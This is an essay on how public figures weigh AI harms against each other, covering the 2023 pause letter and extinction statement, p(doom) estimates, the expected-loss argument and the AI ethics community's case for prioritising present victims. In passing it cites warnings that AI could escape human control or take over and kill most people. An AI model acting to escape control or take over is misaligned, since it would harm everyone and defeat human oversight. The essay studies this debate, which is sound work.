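# Weighing AI Harms in Public: Framing, Trust and the Reputation of Advocacy Communities

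## Kinds of harm trade-off statement and who makes them

Artificial intelligence already harms some people, and many researchers think that later systems could harm everyone. People who speak about AI in public therefore often weigh one harm against another, or harms against benefits. A harm trade-off statement is a public statement in which the speaker does this and says or implies which consideration should give way. In May 2023 a group of scientists and company heads declared that lowering the chance of AI driving humanity extinct should be "a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the declaration, announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Five months later Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a young father in prison because of biased facial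 recognition software and asked, "is that not existential for his family?" The White House archive lists the speech as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In autumn 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Cybernews responded with an angry editorial, *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*.

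Harris was playing on the technical term "existential risk", which means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any event that kills or disempowers very large numbers of people. Everyday harm is harm that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest, deepfake abuse, lost work or a chatbot's part in a suicide. Speakers on every side face accusations of minimisation, which means making a harm seem small or its victims unimportant, intentionally or not.

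### Four claims a speaker can make

A severity comparison is a claim that one harm is worse than another. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, made one when he ranked the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on bias in AI, below the danger of machines taking over. Taken literally, such a claim leaves open how bad the lesser harm is and whether anyone should act on it. A broken hip is worse than a broken wrist, but both need treatment. The comparison still sounds like minimisation because people seldom rank harms aloud for no reason, so a victim of the lesser harm may fairly wonder what she will lose as a result. Harris responded by disputing how severity was measured. Extinction is far worse than one wrongful imprisonment when counted in lives, but the imprisoned man may lose almost everything.

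Many speakers rank the harms the other way round. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, told readers of the technology site VentureBeat that he worried less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill other people. That comparison alone doesn't support his headline's advice that readers shouldn't worry either, since the smaller of two worries may still be large.

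A priority claim is a claim that people should work on one harm before another, so it concerns money, staff and parliamentary time. Priorities need not follow severity. A government could think extinction the worse outcome and still start with faulty welfare software because it knows how to fix that. The signatories of the extinction statement hedged their claim by calling extinction risk "a" priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not mention everyday harms from AI or say that cases like the wrongly jailed father's matter less. But attention is limited, and people who work on such cases can guess that they will get less of it.

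Two months earlier DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, had argued that present victims should come first. Gebru and her co-writers wanted the public to focus on "the very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies, and they called the powerful machine minds that other people warned about "imaginary". That word also makes a harm seem small, though the writers would answer that they were describing the evidence.

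An acceptance claim is a claim that some harm is worth accepting for the sake of a benefit. Altman's remark is a clear example, and its vagueness caused much of the backlash. He didn't specify the "bad things", so his critics supplied their own. Cybernews reported that Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Altman meant tens of millions of lost jobs, a surveillance state or mass extinction. The privacy company Proton added a condition on Altman's behalf: "As long as they happen to you." Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker objected that Altman had no business deciding for humanity at all. An exact list of harms would have partly answered Sanders but not Pritzker.

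Predicting that people will accept a harm is different from urging them to accept it, but headlines can blur the difference. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* concerns Tekedra Mawakana, co-CEO of the robotaxi company Waymo. An interviewer asked her whether society would accept a self-driving car's part in a fatal crash if such cars had cut road deaths overall. "I think that society will," Mawakana said, and added that the challenge was to hold companies to a high enough bar on safety. The headline reported her answer but left out the question's assumption that road deaths had fallen.

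Some acceptance claims never mention the harm to be accepted. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, and Fortune (2023) quoted him going on to call deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He attributes all the deaths to delay, implying that preventing them outweighs any harm from speed, and does not mention the people that harm would affect.

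In a gamble claim, a speaker says that their own work carries a chance of disaster but continues it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on the values of its Claude models, describes AI as potentially among the most dangerous technologies in history and the company's decision to build it as "a calculated bet". Some speakers give a number, their p(doom), which is their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. During the warnings of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put his at more than 10% within a decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post, which introduces the figure with "I personally think". The summary box of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presents the same figure as Anthropic's own estimate.

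People who make gamble claims are still open to a charge of callousness, even though the harm may never happen and would affect everyone, themselves included, if it did. The other people at risk never agreed to the bet, and calmly stating a probability of harm and then going back to work suggests that the risk is tolerable. Anthropic's defence is that rivals with fewer scruples would dominate if it stopped alone. That explains why the company continues, but not who gave it permission to take the risk.

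### The speakers

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its institutions include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. According to the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*, most members of this community would probably agree that AI safety covers every harm from AI systems, but in practice they often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition. Their finding also means that a funder can imply that some harms matter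 more than others by how it labels a grant programme.

The AI ethics community is made up of researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with discrimination, labour, surveillance and other present harms. It includes Gebru, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender, and groups such as AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute. Its members object to the ranking of harms, and some also question whether the forecast of extinction belongs in the comparison. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, told Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable and that they otherwise resemble religious arguments.

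Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where effort does the most good, has supplied much of the AI safety community's money and many of its people. Its members began by comparing charities, asking, for instance, how many lives the same sum would save if spent on one disease instead of another. They rank causes routinely, which may be why some are slow to notice how a ranking sounds to people whose problems are near the bottom.

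Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because the people who may live then could vastly outnumber those alive today. On this view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths it caused, because it would also prevent those future lives. DAIR called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. A caption in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* describes longtermists as believing that humans must do whatever it takes to reach a "techno-utopia", a summary few longtermists would accept.

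AI companies are in an awkward position because they sell the technology they warn about. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, while the leaders of Meta did not. Tim Miller, who co-directed a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, saw the warnings as advertising. He told the Australian technology magazine Information Age (2023) that the more companies overhype the technology, the more people will think it worth buying. But this can't explain all the signatures. Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

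Those who want faster development include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who present their case as hopeful. The notes to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) oppose a prevailing pessimism and promise growth, abundance and support for marginalised communities. Wanting speed does not commit anyone to an acceptance claim. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes slowing down but denies that there is a trade-off. He holds that development can never come at the expense of safety, as Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* relays from a CBS interview.

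### How the dispute became public

The argument reached a wide audience in late March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised four questions, in turn about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and loss of control over civilisation. In their first footnote they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had warned about the harms of large language models.

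The four objected within days, in a reply that DAIR published on 31 March. They welcomed the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. That was a little harsh, since the signatories had raised propaganda and automation and wanted developers to be liable for harm. But they wrote of these mostly as decisions still to come, and didn't mention the workers who filter a model's toxic output or the artists whose pictures went into its training data. Mitchell put the objection more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

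A statement can minimise a harm without its writers intending to. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had already paused. In a footnote to their reply, Gebru and her colleagues objected that eugenics is a real practice that has done real harm since the nineteenth century, not something "only" potentially catastrophic. They added the word "only", but a reader could infer it from the letter even if nobody at the Institute meant it.

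The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its organisers kept it to 22 words because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and a short text might open up discussion. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling, but the sentence that newspapers printed was too short to include this.

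Miller called it "ridiculous" to put AI on a level with nuclear war, and Bender compared the signatories to people shouting "Look a monster!" to draw attention away from data theft and bias. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who had signed, answered in Information Age that the big difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated AI. He and Miller were partly arguing about different things, since Miller disputed that the threats were equally severe and Goldstein defended making AI a priority. The objection Brauner and Chan heard most often was that the statement distracted from present harms. They disagreed because they thought present harms and the risks the statement warned about share root causes, such as competitive pressure and weak accountability.

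In November the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park for a summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that more than 100 civil society groups had already written to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity that marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Harris gave her speech in London on the opening day.

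*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, does not openly rank harms, but its wording and agenda give priority to frontier risks. The delegates called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. However, they described action on frontier risks as "especially urgent", and the programme of work at the end covers only those risks.

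In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a response from AlgorithmWatch, Marsh explained that such things matter to his side because the question of who gets attention is also a question of who gets power. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spends on advocacy. The comparison is uneven because it sets a whole industry against a single fund, but correcting for that would hardly close the gap.

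### Trust, framing and salience

Much of the argument over these statements is about how audiences react to them, and audiences can react badly for different reasons. Trust in a speaker combines judgements of her competence (whether she knows what she is talking about), honesty (whether she says what she believes) and goodwill (whether she cares about the people listening). A single comparison can raise one of these and lower another. Mawakana said that companies must be "open and honest" about the fact that their cars are not perfect, and a listener might credit her honesty while questioning her goodwill. The same listener may find a researcher who gives a p(doom) and keeps his job both candid and reckless, and Khlaaf's complaint about falsifiability would also count against the researcher's competence.

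Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, or which of several equivalent wordings to use. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is the same as a less than 90% chance of survival, though few people would react to the two the same way. Choosing what to stress is more common in this dispute. The letter's drafters wrote of digital minds that not even their creators can control, while the "Stochastic Parrots" team wrote that accountability lies with the builders. Both were describing the same industry, but the first description would lead readers to look for a way to restrain machines, and the second for a company to regulate.

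Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is how high they rank an issue among the problems that matter most. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented this as growing public sentiment. The figure measures concern, and someone can agree with that claim while rarely thinking about AI. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from everyday harm is mainly about salience, because a person can worry about both harms at once, but only a few issues can be at the top of anyone's list.

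## The case for ranking catastrophe above everyday harm

Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody has a reason to argue openly that the public should rank extinction above other AI harms. The argument is short, and most of its steps are hard to reject individually.

### The steps of the argument

Harms differ in size, and some are permanent. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare) and probability. A stolen car is a personal and "endurable" loss, a fatal crash is personal and "terminal", a genocide is terminal for a whole people, and an existential risk is terminal for humanity.

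*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) gives a longtermist argument for why permanence matters by comparing two imagined nuclear wars. One kills 99% of people, but over thousands of years the survivors' descendants may repopulate the world. The other kills everyone and leaves the planet barren forever. If we count only people alive today, the second war is about 1% deadlier. It is vastly worse only if we also count the generations who would never be born. People who warn about AI can often make their case without counting those generations, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be catastrophic enough.

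Comparing harms by counting people also assumes impartial beneficence, which means caring equally about everyone's welfare, including that of strangers. A mother who saves her own child before two strangers' children hasn't miscounted, though most people would want a health minister to give every child equal weight.

Money and working hours spent helping one group can't be spent on another. The same longtermist says the movement tends to choose between projects by asking how many lives a project would save or improve (importance), how few people already work on the problem (neglectedness) and how easy it is to make progress (tractability). At the time, funders spent roughly $200 million a year on longtermist causes, while philanthropists alone gave climate change between $5 billion and $9 billion, so an extra dollar would plausibly do more good if spent on longtermist causes. But this test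 doesn't clearly favour work on extinction over work on everyday AI harm, because Marsh's lobbying comparison suggests that campaigners on everyday harm are short of money too.

The last step in the argument is that honesty requires people to say which harm they think matters more. A funder who privately puts extinction far ahead while telling applicants that all harms matter equally would be deceiving them. But people can be honest without volunteering every comparison they believe. A cancer charity, for example, can raise money without announcing that cancer is worse than blindness. The case for stating a ranking is strongest when someone asks the speaker directly or when the speaker is spending public money, and weak when the speaker brings up somebody else's cause unprompted.

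A speaker who ranks causes also has to make clear what question she is answering. Longtermists, according to their defender, ask how to do the most good "on the margin", with the next dollar or the next career. The defender adds that almost all of them would agree that society should spend much more on climate change than it does. But an audience that hears "extinction matters more" may well take it as advice about how to divide the whole budget.

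### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that existing systems are certain to kill 10,000. Both figures are only illustrations. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so the catastrophe comes to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths,

which is 8,000 times the everyday toll. The order reverses only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 in a million. Someone who thinks that the 1% is a thousand times too high still gets 80,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as the existing systems cause. This is why people who make the argument can be relaxed about whether the true figure is 10% or 2%.

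The 80 million deaths are an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

Anyone who bases a budget on this sum assumes that somebody knows the probability at least roughly. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, doubted this in remarks quoted by Oxford Political Review (2019). He thought it hard to know how likely AI was to destroy humanity or how anyone could prevent it, so he would not divert any money from existing charities. By August 2024, he was urging governments in a Project Syndicate column to treat existential risks with the seriousness they deserve.

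Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is low, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*. If such dangers had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, humanity's odds of lasting its 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. People haven't yet lived alongside machines smarter than themselves for even one century, so the same reasoning can't put an upper limit on the danger from AI.

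The low threshold is also a weakness. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that few people could prove that the chance of an alien invasion killing everyone is below 1.25 in a million, yet governments do not worry much about one. They also grant that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. A speaker therefore needs independent reasons to believe that AI is dangerous. The argument depends mostly on those reasons, because the multiplication only shows how much follows if they are good.

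The argument also depends on extra effort changing the probability of catastrophe. Suppose some sum of money could prevent half of the everyday deaths, saving 5,000 people. To save as many in expectation, the same money spent on preventing catastrophe would have to lower its chance by 5,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or from 1% to about 0.99994%. Much of the argument's appeal is that this sounds easy. But nobody can measure so small a change or be sure of its direction, since research meant to make AI safer may also make it more useful and hasten its development. By contrast, people who repair faulty welfare software can at least count the families who get their payments back.

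Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on the same newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that policymakers need to know what difference an intervention would make. One can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming humans do nothing, but the chance is lower if the estimate includes human activity, because people who saw an asteroid coming would probably try to divert it. People who give a p(doom) seldom explain whether it already includes the efforts they are asking others to make.

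Geoffrey Hinton ranked AI above climate change as a threat in May 2023, but he also said of AI, "It's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). By the effective altruists' own tests, that uncertainty counts against spending heavily on any particular remedy, though it supports funding the search for one.

A person who accepts the probabilities may still refuse to add losses across people. Each of the 8 billion faces a 1% chance of death, while each of the 10,000 victims faces certain death and so has the stronger individual complaint. No single person suffers the 80 million expected deaths. But someone who never adds up losses will struggle to explain why a rescuer should save a thousand people instead of one. The longtermist replying to critics also argues that a moral view is of no use for setting priorities if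 it offers no way to choose between preventing a murder, a genocide and extinction. Still, a person can think genocide far worse than murder and doubt that a small chance of an enormous loss is equivalent to a certain smaller one.

The sum also counts only deaths, so the 10,000 does not include the young father Harris described, who was jailed because of a faulty face match. Health economists turn illness and disability into fractions of a lost year of life. One could try the same for wrongful imprisonment or a deepfake, but victims might dispute the judgements behind the fractions.

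### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker, May 2023

Hinton made news on 1 May 2023 by leaving Google after a decade to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The next day he told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle", according to Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. In the same interview he said the concerns that Timnit Gebru and others had raised at Google before him were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

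Gebru had not had that choice, because Google fired her in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on the harm AI does to marginalised people, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had also forced out, said she was upset that Hinton had kept quiet during his years of influence at the company. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

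Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military drone contract. She says the company pushed her out, and Google says she chose to go. She told Fast Company that she hadn't seen Hinton at any of the rallies and that people who stay silent when colleagues lose their jobs are endorsing the punishment. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers feel them most. She took Hinton, who had millions of dollars and stakes in many AI start-ups, to be saying "Those aren't existential to me".

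Hinton had ranked the harms, but Whittaker answered as though he had denied that the everyday ones mattered. He also used "existential" to mean a threat to the species, while she used it to mean a threat to a person's life, as Harris would six months later. By Bostrom's definition Hinton was right, almost trivially, because discrimination by software doesn't threaten to end humanity. But this would not have satisfied Whittaker, because much of her complaint was about his conduct. By her account he had not supported Gebru, so his ranking sounded like an excuse. She also rejected his forecast, and compared talk of conscious machines to children scaring one another with ghost stories.

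Hinton also took nearer dangers seriously. On 5 May he told PBS that there were "quite a few different risks" and named fake news first. Later that year he made the comparison more carefully, writing to Rolling Stone that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, even though these were happening now and people needed to confront them urgently.

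Hinton ranked the harms the same way in both versions, but in the second he compared two threats, whereas on CNN he had compared his own concerns with those of women who had lost their jobs over theirs. By naming humanity as the thing under threat, he removed the ambiguity that Whittaker had seized on. The word "urgently" mattered most because it blocked the inference that a lesser harm can wait. A listener can now accept that extinction is worse and still demand action on biased software this year. Hinton did not explain how to divide money or attention between the two threats, and a critic could fairly answer that it is easy to call something urgent. He also did not address his silence at Google.

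By September 2026, Hinton had found a way to make the warning without ranking anybody's work. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reports that he told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken".

### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom wrote about mass suffering in detached terms before Hinton did. In his 2002 paper he listed Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, earthquakes, both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He called such events tragic for "the people immediately affected", but wrote that for the species as a whole even the worst of them were "mere ripples" on a great sea.

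He was explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risk. Humanity has learned to handle disasters by living through many of them, but nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error. He defended the metaphor by saying that these events had not determined the long-term fate of the species, which is true, and that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The second claim is bolder and less useful to his argument, and he did not try to prove it. A page earlier, he wrote that to call a risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable", and gave the example of a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, which he said would be extremely horrible.

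Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once defended longtermism in a book, made the passage notorious. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres pointed out that the list of ripples included the Holocaust and 40 million civilian deaths in the Second World War. They accused longtermists of reducing morality to "an abstract numbers game", trivialising past atrocities and giving themselves an excuse to dismiss future ones. They also quoted Bostrom's warning against wasting resources on "feel-good projects", language that Singer had called harsh when applied to helping the global poor.

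The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had supposed that 10^14 people might live in the future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, which is 10^-8, would then be worth 10^14 × 10^-8 lives, or a million. Torres illustrated this with a thought experiment in which Greaves and MacAskill choose between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes that tiny change in probability. Torres wrote that, on their view, they would have to toss a coin. Many readers will recoil, and that reaction is evidence against counting future lives as fully as present ones. It is weaker evidence against the AI calculation, which relies only on people who are already alive.

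Longtermists complained, with some justification, that Torres quoted Bostrom selectively. Torres quoted him calling the collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* quotes his next sentence, in which he suggested that people should perhaps view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad". The complaint is weaker for Bostrom's comparison of catastrophes to ripples, because Torres did quote his words about tragedy and the perspective of humankind. Even with those caveats, the metaphor made the deaths seem minor.

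It also circulated without them. In October 2021, a thread about Torres's work on the public forum MetaFilter was titled *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021). The same month, Singer's column, published in The Kathmandu Post as *The hinge of history* (2021), credited Torres with the point that the lens of existential risk can shrink present problems "to almost nothing". Singer was worried about how people reason. Experimenters have since tested a separate question, whether warnings of catastrophe make everyday harms seem smaller to the public. Bostrom has continued to weigh lives, and in a 2026 paper he compared the danger of advanced AI with the deaths it might prevent.

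### Stating a p(doom)

Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains an early estimate similar to p(doom). His subjective opinion was that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided". The figure covered every cause, from engineered viruses to badly programmed superintelligence. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

Speakers now give such figures for AI alone. After Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gathered several. Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei had given 25%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", while Hubinger meant extinction within ten years.

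Critics objected that the figures were guesses presented as measurements. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complained that a percentage makes a prediction "seem math-based", though he did not think the speakers were insincere. In Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying called for closer scrutiny of the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims. They also wanted to drop extinction as the standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. Supporters of the expected-loss argument can easily account for that last point by replacing 8 billion in the sum with 2 billion.

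The fullest version of the objection is Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. It opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the parish records, but no such records exist for extinctions. A skilled forecaster's 17% is informative because she has given the same figure to hundreds of other events and about 17% of them have happened. But her record on elections and ceasefires is little guide to her judgement of an event without precedent. If someone's p(doom) is 30%, neither survival nor extinction would show that the figure was wrong. Published estimates run from 0% to 99%, and the essayist asks what patients would make of cardiologists who disagreed that much over the same scans.

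Benthall, who favours regulating AI, objects that the speakers haven't specified which event they mean. A standard formula defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that thing is. In many extinction scenarios the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear arsenal, and AI only makes disaster easier to cause or more likely. Virologists and arms experts can study those dangers, so a speaker who gives one percentage for "AI" is also making a judgment in fields where she may have no expertise.

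Proponents reply that people who refuse to put a number on the risk of catastrophe still make a judgement about it but hide it. Bostrom argues that nobody has access to the objective risk, so people must act on their best current subjective estimate. A minister who spends nothing on preventing catastrophe because she considers its probability unknowable is acting as if the chance were tiny, or as if nothing she could fund would reduce it, or as if losses don't add up across people. If she stated a figure, her critics could at least see which of these she believed.

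The essayist at the Cosmos Institute anticipates this and answers that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability for the next one. They fund a range of approaches, prefer cheap measures that they can reverse, and set thresholds for observable harm. This is sensible advice, but the minister must still decide how much to spend. She would spend far less on preparing for an alien invasion, so she must have some idea of which danger is more likely. The critics are right that "10%" suggests more precision than anyone has, but "a serious possibility" expresses the same judgement more vaguely.

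Axios reported that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A speaker who means "I can't rule this out, and it frightens me" would do better to say so.

Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), joined the company's board that same week and expressed his fear without a percentage. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". A listener can ask him what more robust alignment would involve, and researchers can test parts of the answer. But the listener would still want to know how likely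 he thinks companies are to go ahead without it.

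## The case for putting present victims first

Someone can accept the arithmetic of the expected-loss argument and still want to help present victims first. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, the sociologist Alex Hanna, AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute have offered five reasons. Present harms are certain, they fall on people with little power, and the people who rank them lower don't suffer them. Money and attention are limited, and talk of catastrophe benefits companies that want to avoid lawsuits now. Most of these critics also doubt that AI could kill everyone, but none of the five reasons depends on that doubt being correct.

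### Harm on the record

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in early 2024, Hanna, who is director of research at DAIR, and Bender listed present harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* cites more than a decade of evidence that automated systems strengthen the organisations that use them and make the people subject to them less secure.

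Evidence of this kind lets people act. An investigator can find out which software matched the wrong face, who bought it and whether the police checked the result. A court can then award damages, and a legislature can see whether arrests fall after it changes the law. Nobody can investigate or remedy an extinction in this way. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), repeats a familiar complaint from the dispute over p(doom), that the odds of an AI disaster are only experts' opinions.

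The obvious objection is that a harm can be certain without being large. Few houses burn down, but most owners insure against fire because the loss would ruin them. Hanna and Bender don't say how many people any of their harms affect, so a reader can't tell whether software has caused dozens of wrongful arrests or thousands. Also, only the past harms are certain. Any estimate of how many arrests a new law would prevent is a forecast too, although a much better grounded one than any p(doom).

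Hanna and Bender tied their case to a low opinion of the technology, writing that language models lacked "the ability to reason". That claim is hard to defend at the end of 2026, but their list of victims doesn't depend on it. A tenant can still lose her flat because of software that reasons well, and landlords are more likely to buy software that works.

### Who suffers the harm

In his response to the Bletchley summit, Marsh argued that the people harmed by software decisions on welfare payments, credit scores and police reports are often those least able to fight back. The AI Now Institute adds that those with power commonly use AI on people who cannot opt out or get mistakes corrected, and that the tools are often invisible to the people they are used on. A claimant who loses her benefits may never learn that a program made the decision, and so may be unable to appeal on that ground.

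Many people think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who has little and can't defend herself. Loi and colleagues go further and say that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of rights as "side-constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. On this view, the police may not jail an innocent man even if it would prevent two other wrongful arrests.

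Side-constraints are a strong objection when a company excuses an injury by pointing to the good it does elsewhere. They are less useful to a foundation deciding whether to fund lawyers for wrongly arrested people or research on controlling advanced AI, because neither grant violates anyone's rights. Extinction would also kill powerless people.

Marsh gives two cases that show what a comparison by size can leave out. In the first, workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic and sometimes traumatising material for ChatGPT. Counting only deaths leaves out both these workers and the wrongly jailed father. Even a more detailed count would omit that particular companies caused the workers' distress and made money from their work. The labelling was meant to make ChatGPT less offensive, so the workers were harmed for the sake of other people's safety.

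Those companies owe the workers something, however likely extinction is. A driver who injures a cyclist can't settle the debt by donating to a malaria charity, even if the money would do more good there.

The second case is Quilicura in Chile, where residents face a Google data centre that, in Marsh's words, "risks exacerbating dangers of drought". This is a forecast, so the line between present and future harm is less clear than the critics suggest, but a hydrologist can check it. Global totals leave out where harm falls. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he thought that people were badly organised to solve climate change and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities, had the best chance of doing so. Quilicura could still run short of water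 even if Schmidt is right about the world's total emissions. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if AI eases the energy problem but not local problems like this one.

### Who does the ranking

Margaret Mitchell aimed her remark that ignoring active harms is a privilege at the people who rank AI harms. Meredith Whittaker developed the thought in an interview excerpted in Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everybody else don't matter until they reach that person too. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, the social scientists Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) write that the job of reducing "existential" risk has largely gone to the actors "who will suffer least" from AI's consequences.

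In the DAIR letter, Gebru and her co-writers said the conversation should instead include immigrants who face "digital border walls", gig workers struggling with their bills, and artists whose work companies have taken. They did not want academics to decide on their own either, because they considered most academics then enjoying the AI boom financially beholden to Silicon Valley.

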